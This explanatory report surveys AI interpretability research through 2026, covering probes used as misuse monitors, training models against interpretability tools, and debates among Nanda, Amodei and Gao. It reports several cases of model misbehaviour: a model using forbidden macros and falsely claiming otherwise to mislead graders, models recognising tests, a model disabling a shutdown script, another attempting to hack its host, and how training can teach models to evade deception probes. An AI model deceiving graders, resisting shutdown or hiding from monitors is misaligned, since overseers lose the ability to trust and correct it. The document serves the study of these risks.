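In other cases, researchers noticed odd behaviour first and used NLAs to look for the cause. Anthropic's automated tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave the answer, so the researchers didn't think it had planned to deceive anyone.

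During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it had not. A person reading the script could have caught this. The NLA's descriptions also suggested a motive, because they referred to misleading whoever graded the work. None of that reasoning appeared in the model's written output.

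Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considered the trend worth watching.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced another way to find unspoken thoughts, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, as Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words, without using a second model to describe the activation. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place these concepts in a band of the model's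 intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can report and reason about, while the rest goes on automatically.

If the comparison holds, a safety team could examine everything a model is ready to say and still miss a dangerous process that works automatically. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a similar concern about NLAs. A model with a planted trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools could detect it.

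### Did the evidence change any decisions?

The clearest correction involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that the model's training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left in the original language, and they found such data. A simple search could also have found it, but only if someone had thought to look.

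Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5 after the experiment, judging it very likely to be one of the most trustworthy systems to date. Part of its evidence was that even the steered model behaved at least about as well as earlier models. The internal tests therefore supported the release, and they gave the public a more accurate account than a score of 0% alone would have.

Anthropic also made a comparable decision without interpretability. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation for not publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often said that it was in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results. Based on what the model wrote, Anthropic assumed that the model was also suspicious when it didn't say so.

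### Probes as everyday monitors

Google and Anthropic have also used model internals to watch for dangerous requests from users. A second language model can do this well, but one as capable as the model it monitors may double the computation needed for every conversation. A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their simplest probe, which scored each token and took the average, was nearly useless on very long prompts. Suppose a prompt contains 900,000 harmless tokens that each score −1 and a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score +5. The average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request.

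Taking the highest score instead solves this problem, but a long harmless prompt then has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high score by accident. One probe that took the highest score raised false alarms on 44% of long, ordinary prompts. The probe the team chose for further experiments averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem most relevant, and then takes the highest average.

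| Monitor | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed newly disguised attacks | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

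In the overall error, a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real users are harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro come out slightly ahead of every probe in Kramár and colleagues' results, although the paper says that one probe outperformed all the language models. The argument for probes is their low cost, since the selected one was more than 10,000 times cheaper to run.

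The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash but twice as many newly disguised attacks. The team therefore let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The findings contributed to probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

Anthropic built a similar system to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. In a test on real traffic, where it could not block anything, the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system.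 It used an eighth as much computation as a two-stage system without probes. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single technique that produced detailed answers to all eight test questions.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes matched medium-sized language models at detecting conversations with serious consequences for users, while using far less compute. The paper proposes similar monitors to detect scheming by the model itself. These would be harder to train, because experts can label dangerous requests more confidently than deception.

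## What happens when models are trained on what interpretability shows?

Google uses probes to detect dangerous requests without changing the model. But developers could also use a probe's readings in training, rewarding the model for how its internals look. This might correct faults that are hard to see in the model's answers. It might also make the probe inaccurate, and the developers would then lose a way of checking the model.

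### Two ways to lower a penalty

Suppose a model lies in 100 of its 1,000 answers. A probe flags 90 of the lies and, to keep things simple, never flags an honest answer. The developers train the model with a penalty of one point for each flag:

penalty = number of lies × share of lies that the probe flags

The penalty falls from 90 to 9. Several different models could have produced this result.

| Model | Lies | Share flagged | Penalty | Lies the probe misses |
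|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Lies less | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Lies less and is harder to read | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |
| Lies as much but is harder to read | 100 | 9% | 9 | 91 |

The developers wanted the model that lies less, but the penalty can't tell them whether they got it.

The wrong result is more likely if lying is rewarded. Suppose each lie also earns half a point, perhaps because users like flattering answers. The model that lies less then scores 10 × 0.5 − 9 = −4, while the one that lies as much as before scores 100 × 0.5 − 9 = 41. But training makes small changes to a model rather than comparing all possible models and picking the one with the highest score, so the outcome also depends on which model is easier to reach.

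A penalty can also suppress thoughts that help keep a model safe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's guide to the field, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which had sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, became more aggressive when Anthropic suppressed its features for security risks and unsafe code. The model had apparently been using those features to recognise unsafe actions and hold back. Anthropic was steering the model, not training it, but penalising the same features in training might remove the same restraint.

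Inspection also creates some selection pressure for models that look good to the interpretability tool. A company that examines eight finished models and releases the one that looks best applies this pressure only once, while training can apply it at every step.

When Olah and his colleagues proposed giving models feedback on their process, they warned that a model might learn to fool its inspectors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote more strongly in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He expected such training to produce some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that were harder to detect. In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique". He wanted developers to train only on a model's final output, and to reserve its reasoning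 and the tools for reading it for detecting misbehavior.

### What Goodfire is trying to do

The dispute intensified in February 2026 because of Goodfire, a San Francisco company that develops and sells interpretability tools. Anthropic had joined a $50 million investment in the company the year before. According to Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into systems people can understand and steer. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

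That month, Thomas McGrath, one of Goodfire's founders, set out the company's plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. At present, he wrote, developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. He wanted them to be able to see what a model was about to learn from each example and choose what it kept. For instance, a model trained on arithmetic written in the voice of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. An SAE can show which features the text is strengthening, and developers could then keep the improvement in arithmetic without the pirate voice.

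McGrath admitted that blocking the pirate features wouldn't be enough, because training on the text still rewards talking like a pirate, so the network learns another way to do it. He wanted methods that avoid "fighting backprop", or pushing against what the model learns from the training data. He also imagined giving a language model a written set of principles and having it decide what another model should learn from each example.

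Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, gave the company's first demonstration. They tried to reduce hallucinations, or false claims, in the long answers of Google's Gemma 3 12B:

1. Two probes pick out factual claims in an answer and estimate which are false.
2. A prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim.
3. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and training rewards high scores.

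The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The new model therefore can't raise its score by changing its own activations alone, and has to change what it writes. A language model also checks whether the text is clear and on topic, which makes it harder to earn a reward with nonsense.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing its answer, which seems to have made it more careful afterwards, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31% without any training, so the 58% reduction reflects monitoring as much as training.

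Prasad and colleagues also estimated that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, while having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims by searching the web would have cost at least $344,064. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, so it hadn't improved just by saying less.

The scoring probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, because training had rewarded the model for scoring well on those probes, though Prasad and colleagues accepted that more training might change the result. They could also measure success without the probes, by having Gemini look up the claims. This check wasn't fully independent, because Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes. A company that trained a model against a deception probe would find success harder to measure, because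 it couldn't look up what the model intended.

### How much pressure does each use put on the tool?

"Training on interpretability" covers several practices, some much riskier than others. The mildest is using a tool to improve the training data. In 2025, Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* proposed tracing bad behaviour back to the data that caused it. Anthropic researchers did something similar when they used interpretability tools to find the mistranslated examples behind Claude's unexpected Russian. They could fix the data without rewarding the model for how it looked to the tools. But a company that kept changing its data until a probe stopped detecting a problem would also be selecting for a model that the probe doesn't flag.

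Developers can also steer a model during training, by adding a steering vector or removing an unwanted direction from its activations. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, thought this might work best when the model had another easy way to do well. For example, a model trained on insecure code may start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. It could learn the coding habit without becoming worse in general, so the steering only has to make training favor the narrow change over the general one. If the model could only do the task by using the unwanted direction, the steering would have to withstand much more pressure from training.

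Rewarding a model for its probe score puts the probe under more direct pressure. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Developers can also calculate how every weight should change to lower the probe's score. Nanda expected this to be worse, because the calculation shows precisely how to break the probe. One critic in the comments thought reinforcement learning might do wider damage, because a reward could teach the model to avoid other probes as well, while calculating changes through one probe might make only that probe fail.

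Nanda also worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so. If developers leave the probe alone and it stops working, they can probably train a new one afterwards. But if they keep replacing it during training, they may teach the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. A commenter questioned this, since a model that has moved its information once and remained readable might do the same again. Nanda replied that each replacement adds pressure against being readable at all.

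In experiments, some interpretability tools stayed accurate after models were trained against them, while others became much less reliable, according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of the research.

### Could a different kind of AI avoid the problem?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agreed with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models. He allowed one exception, for tools good enough to detect every bad thought, but considered such tools unlikely. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports one hopeful sign: Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, estimated from a sample of 500 neurons that about 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, had one main meaning. Nanda doubted that such work could guarantee a complete picture of a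 model, and Byrnes's exception requires a nearly complete one.

Byrnes based his own hope on the human brain. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see. He took this to mean that the brain's reward system can respond to the contents of a belief, so evolution already uses a form of interpretability in training. In his account, people can't easily escape the feeling by changing the belief, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Experience updates beliefs according to whether they predict what happens next, while rewards update desires. A reward can therefore make someone want to help the friend without directly changing the belief.

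Language models have no such separation, and nobody knows how to add one without making them less capable. About a week later, Byrnes also corrected himself, noting that if a system happened on a plan that deceived people without setting off the alarm, the rewards would still teach it to repeat the plan. He presented the idea as worth studying and didn't claim that it would make an advanced AI safe.

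### The argument over Goodfire

Nanda's defence also covered today's models. He argued that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he saw no basic reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He thought internals might even be the best place to check whether a model did something for the right reasons.

A critic answered that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing left to check. This is a good reason to treat internals differently, at least until there are several tools that fail in different ways. Nanda thought there might already be such tools, since training that breaks a linear probe may leave others working. He also questioned how much there was to lose, because he didn't yet trust any lie detector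 and considered interpretability's role in Anthropic's safety reports experimental. Anthropic's later use of NLAs before releases somewhat weakens this second point, because companies now have more evidence to lose.

The other disagreement was about what Goodfire would sell. A participant in *themanxloiner's shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, said the company's whole value lay in measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. Someone from Goodfire, apparently McGrath, replied that he would endorse the technique for a frontier model only if the problem of training and testing with the same tools had a strong solution. Nanda said that none of the work he had seen Goodfire do for real customers involved training on interpretability. However, Goodfire's *Customer Stories* gives interpretable training as an example of one of the company's two main uses.

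Nanda doubted that the largest AI companies would pay Goodfire much for methods they could rediscover, and he thought the methods would be awkward to fit into their training systems. One commenter said he could make the necessary changes in a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that adding a reward from a probe would be easier than he had suggested. He thought smaller companies that adapt open models were more likely customers. In July 2026, Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training models, and showed it reproducing the hallucination method. Silico costs $1,000 a month per user, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The method may therefore spread even if no frontier company buys it.

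Another critic worried that if training on a probe seemed to stop models cheating on their tasks, companies would probably use it unless somebody had shown that it only hid the cheating. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily test this, and that finding out how dangerous such training was should be a high priority. Any warning they published would still help only if companies took notice of it.

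### When a better model is harder to check

Training on interpretability results can improve a model while making the evidence about it less reliable. Suppose that 100 models are deceptive and a probe detects 90 of them. If a company holds back every model the probe flags, it releases 10 deceptive models. If it instead trains all 100 against the probe, 70 might become honest while the other 30 stay deceptive but no longer trigger the probe. The company would then release 30 deceptive models instead of 10, even though training had improved most of them.

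But if the company would have ignored the warnings, the training reduces the number of deceptive models it releases from 100 to 30. So whether the training does good or harm depends on what the company would have done with the probe's results, as well as on how well the method works.

Training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. This challenges interpretability's reputation as a safe bet more than the risk of faster AI progress does, because the harm can come from a sincere attempt to make a model safe. How much it matters depends on the fault the probe detects. If a hallucination probe stops working, developers can still check the model's claims against the facts, but they may have no replacement for a deception probe.

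### Keeping some tools out of training

The usual safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. The July review would allow training on internals as long as developers keep other measures whose errors aren't correlated with those of the measures they train on. In the same example, if a second tool detects 80% of the remaining 30 deceptive models, 6 get through, fewer than the original 10. But if the second tool depends on the same information as the probe, it may miss all 30.

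Using both tools only for inspection would let through even fewer. If their errors were independent, the second tool would catch 8 of the 10 models the probe missed, leaving 2. But the company would have to hold back the other 98, while training would give it 70 honest models to release. A company under pressure to release something might find the inspection-only plan very hard to keep to.

Goodfire suggested dividing the tools by how much compute they use. Training needs tools that use little, such as SAEs, because they run constantly. A final test happens once, so it can use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. McGrath acknowledged that many of today's tools share assumptions about how models represent things, which limits how independent the tools can be. He called all the proposed solutions "currently hypothetical" and said they would need extensive testing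 before anyone used them on a frontier model.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a stricter rule. Companies would run their safety tests on the version of a model from before any training on interpretability, trust the later version no more than the earlier one, and make both equally available. The reasoning is that if a company keeps alternating between training for ability and removing whatever its tools catch, the bad behaviour that survives will be the kind the tools miss. Testing the earlier version avoids relying on evidence that this training has made unreliable, but it can't reveal a fault that the model picked up later. The rule would therefore work best if training on interpretability came last and was short, so that it had little chance to teach the model anything else.

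## How far did leading researchers revise their claims between 2023 and 2026?

Some of the researchers with the highest hopes for interpretability publicly changed their minds. Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind gave up on understanding a model completely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic grew more hopeful around the same time, and Leo Gao of OpenAI was still defending complete understanding as a goal in December 2025. They disagreed about how much the research could achieve, but none of them concluded that it did more harm than good.

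### What Nanda hoped for in 2023

In February 2023, Nanda told AXRP that the core of the field was working out how a single trained model functions, however long that takes. He had recently discovered how a small network did modular addition. As he later told 80,000 Hours, results like this made it seem possible that researchers could eventually understand everything important in a model. He knew they might well fall short, but he thought the chance of getting very far made it worth trying.

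That December, Nanda debated the subject in writing with Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), both sides used the narrow, bottom-up definition of the field. Nanda basically accepted that the work wasn't yet useful for anything outside interpretability, though he hesitated to call it very far from useful. The Redwood side was sceptical but still thought it reasonable to put some resources into the field.

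Nanda and the Redwood side disagreed about how good an explanation has to be. Nanda's best example was an attention head in GPT-2 small that makes the model less likely to repeat words from earlier in the text. Researchers he was mentoring had tried to account for everything the head did on ordinary text. When they restricted the head to reducing repetition, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's loss. When they restricted it further, to match a more specific account of how it reduces repetition, it kept only 30–40%. The Redwood side replied that this wasn't a complete explanation, and that safety might require "many nines of reliability".

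Greenblatt suggested a threshold of about 99% for large models. His argument depends on how researchers score an explanation. They run the explanation in place of the model and see how much of the model's skill at predicting text survives:

share explained = (baseline loss − loss with the explanation) / (baseline loss − loss of the model)

The baseline might be a program that predicts each word only from how common it is. Even a weak language model does far better, so most of the scale measures abilities that weak models already have. If, to use invented figures, the baseline's loss were 7.0, GPT-3.5's 2.1 and GPT-4's 2.0, an explanation of GPT-4 that predicted text only as well as GPT-3.5 would score (7.0 − 2.1) / (7.0 − 2.0), or 98%. The missing 2% could contain everything that made GPT-4 more capable than GPT-3.5, including whatever made it more dangerous.

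Nanda called this a compelling point. He replied that GPT-4 was probably much better in a few crucial places, which researchers might be able to study directly, rather than slightly better everywhere. The Redwood side challenged him to have his students pick a task that small models couldn't do, such as hard multiple-choice questions, and see whether their explanation of a large model recovered 80% of its advantage. The Redwood side expected the students to fail, and Nanda wasn't very optimistic either.

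Nanda never accepted the 99% threshold, but he said he would be notably less optimistic about the field if he did. In 2023 he was already pessimistic about enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and rule out the dangerous ones, so some of his later doubts go back at least that far.

### Would better tools clear up the mess?

Nanda was hopeful partly because much of the apparent mess inside models might come from superposition, in which case better SAEs would clear it up. The Redwood side accepted that this argument was coherent, but pointed out that anyone who makes it concedes that the field's existing results are poor, and so can't cite them as signs of success.

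In the comments, Lucius Bushnaq questioned whether SAEs would find the concepts a model uses. He imagined a network that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty numbers for properties such as furriness, size and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", but those layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the network would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns. The SAE's features would accurately describe the animals in the data but mislead researchers about how the network draws them.

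Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought this objection was weaker for language models. The drawing network always does one thing, whereas a language model can do a huge number of things but does only a few of them on any input. A method that assumes most features are inactive therefore suits language models better.

Even a nearly complete explanation might not settle whether a model was scheming. The Redwood side in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* imagined that researchers had translated a whole model into an enormous program with understandable variables. Each part might make sense on its own while the parts together amounted to a scheme nobody had noticed. So even if the field went well, its evidence was unlikely to reduce the odds of a scheming model by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would lower a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) to about 2.4% (odds of 1 to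 40).

### Nanda's change of mind

In May 2025, Nanda wrote that he no longer believed two claims made by people in AI safety: that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI, and that it was the only one. He rejected them partly because interpretability tools miss things and can't show that a model contains no deception. He didn't say when he had believed them. On AXRP in 2023, he had already allowed for other ways to understand AI systems, so at least one of his public statements had been more cautious than the view he gave up.

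This revision concerned whether interpretability would be enough on its own, and he still expected it to add to other safeguards. He also had to correct his argument, which was partly a response to an essay Amodei had published the month before. On a closer reading, he found that Amodei hadn't explicitly called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception.

Nanda also said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded that July and published in September, that he had gone from expecting a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to expecting a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He no longer thought people could realistically understand enough of a model to give the robust guarantees that some wanted. But he thought interpretability had already done useful things for safety and could do many more.

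A less ambitious goal can have a larger expected benefit. Suppose complete understanding would be worth 100 units of safety and had a 5% chance of success, while a more modest result would be worth 10 units and had a 70% chance. Their expected values would be 5 and 7. Other numbers would reverse the comparison, and Nanda gave none, but he said he didn't want anyone to conclude that the field should shrink massively.

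The interview became known for the claim that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead", but those words come from Wiblin's introduction. Nanda was milder near the start of the interview, saying that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well" and that he had been right to find out how far it could go.

Nanda had become much less hopeful about what researchers could understand, but he still thought understanding was good to have. When Wiblin asked how interpretability would help once AGI arrived, Nanda said the argument that convinced him most was that "if you understand a thing that could be dangerous, you are probably safer", and then gave some specific uses. That argument is almost the same as entry 14 on his list from 2022.

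### Google DeepMind changes course

Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda runs, announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. It had adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability, which means trying to solve particular problems on the way to safe AGI and testing whether the solutions work. Nanda (2025) presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

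One reason was that models had become more interesting to study. Some now showed hints of behaviour that researchers had written about for years, such as scheming, exploiting their training or recognising tests. The same progress made the old methods harder to use, because a circuit diagram for one next token explains little about a model that reasons for thousands of tokens, uses tools and reacts to what they return.

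The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own. SAEs still left large errors, which seemed to be more than noise because bigger SAEs found new concepts in what smaller ones had missed. Self-repair was another obstacle. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which obscures what the disabled part was doing. The team saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

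Under the new approach, researchers choose a goal that would help AGI go well, then find a proxy task, a test on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's chain of thought, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail. In an undated conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Nanda said that prompting had solved the last two problems his team had tried.

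In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did, which looks like self-preservation. The team read its reasoning and suspected that it was simply confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

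The researchers never looked at Gemini's activations. The case is good evidence that people trained in interpretability can investigate strange behaviour well, but we can learn little from it about the value of looking inside a model.

Another project did use a model's internals. Researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the simpler model it came from. Their predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. Given the word "Wait", the simpler model could continue fairly well. The researchers guessed that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the simpler model write the answers, used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, and triggered backtracking in the simpler model with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered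 a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

This project began with curiosity, and the team still encourages curiosity within limits. It advises researchers to explore for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a test that could show them wrong. They can continue after that, but should do so deliberately.

### What the team did not give up

The team described reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and didn't call ambitious research useless or ask everyone to stop it. It argued that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good with a pragmatic project. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven science the field needs, but agreed that some researchers should do it. They answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether they were just giving up. They had given up on complete reverse-engineering but still wanted to help make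 AGI go well.

Their advice depends partly on when AGI might arrive. They wanted their work to be useful within about ten years, and they gave special weight to the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years, because research they did now would matter most in that case. Someone confident that AGI was many decades away would have less reason to follow their advice.

The team also widened its scope. It defined mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand its behaviour, but said it would now work on anything that involved either internals or understanding. That includes subtracting a steering vector to stop a model recognising a test, which uses internals without explaining much, and reading the chain of thought, which can explain behaviour without using internals. The team said this broader programme wasn't really mechanistic interpretability.

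The broader definition makes the revision harder to measure. Suppose a team had ten successes in a year: two from reverse-engineering, three from probes and steering vectors, and five from prompts and written reasoning. Only the first two would count as interpretability under the old definition, but all ten would under the new one. The claim that "interpretability is useful" could therefore become easier to defend even if reverse-engineering had not improved.

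The new strategy also closely resembles what the Redwood side had recommended in 2023. They had urged Nanda to try immediately useful projects, whether or not these used reverse-engineering, and to compare the results with simpler methods. They could accept supporting interpretability for a while to give it time to develop, even if simpler methods did better, but they still wanted researchers to make the comparisons. Google DeepMind thanked Shlegeris, Greenblatt, Stephen Casper and others for making many of these points first.

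### Amodei's 2027 target

Anthropic sounded confident in 2023 about interpreting larger models, and by April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was even more optimistic. He wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the goal had often felt very distant, but that recent breakthroughs, especially in tracing circuits, had convinced him that researchers had a real chance of reaching it.

In April 2025, Dario Amodei stated a goal for Anthropic and made a separate, more ambitious prediction. The company aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His prediction was for something like a medical scan that would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this in 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035, if progress continued on its current course.

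Amodei wasn't sure his scan would be ready in time. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, well before the scan. He called for more people to join the field and for other companies to invest in it. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability, but thought it was too early to require the scans. He also argued that controls on exporting chips to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems.

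Anthropic could meet its 2027 goal without refuting Nanda. The goal is to reliably detect most of a model's faults, and a tool that consistently caught 60 out of 100 would do that, even if the 40 it missed included the most dangerous. The near-certain safeguards that Nanda ruled out a month after Anthropic set the goal would have to do much better.

Amodei also did not claim that interpretability would be sufficient. He expected developers to use the scan together with methods for training and aligning models, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to check whether it is working. But he did make large claims for interpretability, suggesting that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks.

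One of his measures of progress was too high. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would mean researchers had found about 3% of them. But only about 12 million of the features in Anthropic's dictionary ever activated, which lowers the share to a little over 1%.

Results from 2026 suggest that the 2027 goal was difficult. Even with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, AI agents without access to the training data usually failed to find the one objective that had been planted. This was a hard test, and it doesn't measure how many ordinary faults the company can detect. Anthropic has also used its tools to find real problems, but this falls far short of reliably detecting most problems.

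Anthropic's researchers don't all work towards complete understanding either. Google DeepMind describes how Jack Lindsey's team of five often starts with an interesting question and explores until it finds something. One project he supervised began by asking what the "Assistant", the character a chatbot plays, is inside the model. After a month or two, the researchers found a direction that seemed to represent it. They could then ask practical questions, such as whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds such tests useful for checking a final result but is wary of letting them guide the research. His approach is similar to Google DeepMind's, though he gives curiosity a larger role.

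### Gao's case for complete understanding

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defended the aim that Nanda's team had abandoned. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but said he was giving only his personal opinion.

Gao compared simple tests of a model to debugging a program by making it print messages. The programmer learns a little from each message but may form a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state, so the programmer may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought that understanding a model's mechanisms would help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour.

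His other argument was that AGI will probably look very different from today's models. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. Similarly, someone who fixes a program by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears can't tell whether the fix will survive the next update.

Gao also argued that researchers can measure their progress in ambitious research. They can test whether an explanation predicts when a feature will be active, and whether a circuit still works when they remove information it supposedly doesn't need. Every existing method scored zero on the strictest tests he could think of, so researchers had to use weaker ones. He saw this as room for improvement and wanted the field to value stricter tests, even when the results looked no more impressive than earlier ones.

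His evidence of progress was OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity. He compared it with the 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between names such as "Mary" and "John". That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not cover the feed-forward blocks. The newer method explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often understand a whole circuit in a day.

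The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. To find out whether a circuit can do the task on its own, researchers replace everything outside it with average activations. For the older circuit, the averages came from sentences like the ones being studied, which can preserve information that all those sentences share. The OpenAI researchers averaged over the model's general training text, which removes more of that shared information.

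But the two explanations are of different models. The OpenAI researchers trained new models from scratch to make the circuits simple, whereas the 2022 researchers studied GPT-2 as it was. Gao acknowledged this, and guessed that researchers could extend the method to existing models. He also admitted that neurons picked at random from the new models were generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, and that the method couldn't scale to the leading models. He hoped instead to produce a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 and learn from it how to interpret one like GPT-2.

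Gao conceded that complete understanding might be impossible, but thought the benefits of achieving it would be hard to match. Nanda had made a similar bet a few years earlier. The two had seen much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether to keep making that bet.

One commenter asked what complete understanding would mean, since no person could hold all the details of a large model in their head. A person could look up the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model made it wrong. The goal might then be an answer that is much more reliable than a simple test gives, though not certain. The commenter doubted this would work well in practice because of self-repair, and asked why anyone would still call it ambitious. Even so, the commenter liked most of the projects Gao described and wanted them to continue,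 partly because they might still apply to very different AI systems.

### Do practical tests reward the wrong research?

Gao and Google DeepMind's team both want researchers to test their ideas, but they disagree about which tests count. The team would judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, whereas Gao would accept a more faithful circuit as progress in itself. Gao's plan also begins with models about the size of GPT-2 small. The team holds projects on such small models to a higher standard, because the quirks of those models may not carry over to the leading ones.

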